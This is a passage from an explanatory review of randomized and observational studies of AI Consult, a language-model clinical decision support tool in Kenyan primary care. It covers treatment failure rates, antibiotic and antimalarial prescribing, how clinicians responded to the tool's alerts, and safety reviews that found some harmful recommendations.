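A second study measured patient outcomes more thoroughly. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and telephoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had been assigned AI Consult decided whether treatment had failed. Failure meant that the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

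Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher (*p* = 0.13).

The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, accounted for 23% of patients in the group with the tool but only 8.6% in the other. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, the raw percentages are misleading. The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

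The trial was large enough to detect a 50% drop in failures but not a smaller one. Detecting a modest difference in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

Other features of the trial may have hidden a benefit. It began in the same network four days after the first study ended. Some of the clinicians now working without AI Consult may have used it in the first study and kept some of what they learned. Agweyu and colleagues also added no incentives to follow the advice, whereas Korom and colleagues considered active encouragement essential.

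The trial was more independent of OpenAI than the first study. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and OpenAI had no part in its design or analysis, although the company had given Penda computing credits and technical advice. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

### Why fewer errors may not mean fewer sick patients

The trial also found better records. Physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool. The title of the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents the higher ratings as better decisions, but the reviewers again worked from the written record.

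Better decisions might not have changed the main result much, because most colds and bouts of diarrhoea get better even if the patient takes a useless drug. In the first study, physicians found treatment errors in about half of all visits. Treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial, so if errors were as common there, at least 95% of those errors did not lead to a failure within two weeks.

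Two weeks is also too short to reveal some benefits. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes how a clinical officer, Njeri, heard a heart murmur in an infant after AI Consult checked the record. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," Njeri said. If the infant had gone home and stayed well for 14 days, the trial would have counted a failure only if someone had found the defect in that time. A call at two weeks can't measure the harm from antibiotic resistance either.

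### Fever, antibiotics and malaria

Infections were the main reason people came to the clinics. In the trial, 60% of patients had a diagnosis that the researchers classed as febrile or infectious, and 35% had a respiratory one (a patient could have both). Only 59 patients got an antimalarial drug.

The tool made no clear difference to prescribing for these patients:

| | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
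|---|---|---|
| Patients with a temperature of at least 38°C who got antibiotics | 135 of 170 (79%) | 110 of 145 (76%) |
| The same patients, antibiotics given or withheld correctly | 79 of 170 (46%) | 61 of 145 (42%) |
| Antimalarials prescribed without a positive test | 7 of 29 (24%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |

These groups are small, so the tool could have had a moderate effect in either direction. But with or without it, clinicians got the antibiotic decision wrong for more than half of the feverish patients. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that giving antibiotics for a fever is an ingrained habit.

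Across all patients, clinicians with the tool prescribed slightly cheaper or fewer antibiotics, which saved about $0.15 per patient. The model cost about $0.04 per patient to run.

### Ignored alerts and harmful advice

Physicians reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts in the trial and rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

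The physicians thought the clinician's response to the advice was unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians had fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, so they had ignored or only partly followed it in at least 521 of the 716. The review covered only red alerts, so it can't show how many infections the model missed when it gave a green tick.

Ignoring an alert can be fatal, although it is unclear whether that happened in the clearest example. An infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died during the first month of the earlier study. AI Consult had produced several red alerts that recommended oxygen and another check of the infant's breathing. Penda doesn't know whether the clinician saw them, because alerts were not reliably visible at the time.

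In that study, staff filed 12 safety reports. Penda found none in which the tool's advice created a new risk, but in one the tool failed to catch a missed positive test for *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium. In the randomized trial, 27 patients were hospitalized and six died, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool.

A review of the earlier version, which ran when clinicians asked for it, was less reassuring. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026) had physicians examine 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final record. The tool's advice fully removed a risk in the clinician's original notes about as often, in 118 cases (8.0%).

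Penda's own audit of the earlier version had found no unsafe advice in the 99 cases that staff could rate. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, the chance of finding none in 99 would be about 1 in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers probably used different standards, or the tool changed between the reviews. A clinic's own audit is therefore not enough to show that such a tool is safe.

### Evidence from other clinics

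Penda's clinics already had regular audits and feedback, so the tool might help more at clinics with weaker supervision. It could also help less there, because it depends on electronic records that clinicians fill in during the visit.

Comparable evidence from elsewhere is limited. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers Responses to Patient Inquiries*, an observational study from Nigeria, found that health workers gave more accurate and empathetic answers with ChatGPT's help, but it did not measure their patients' health. The two Lahore trials of planted errors used vignettes. Agweyu and colleagues cite two other recent randomized trials, but these tested chatbots, one for primary care and one for referrals to specialists, rather than a model that checks a clinician's record and interrupts when it finds a problem.
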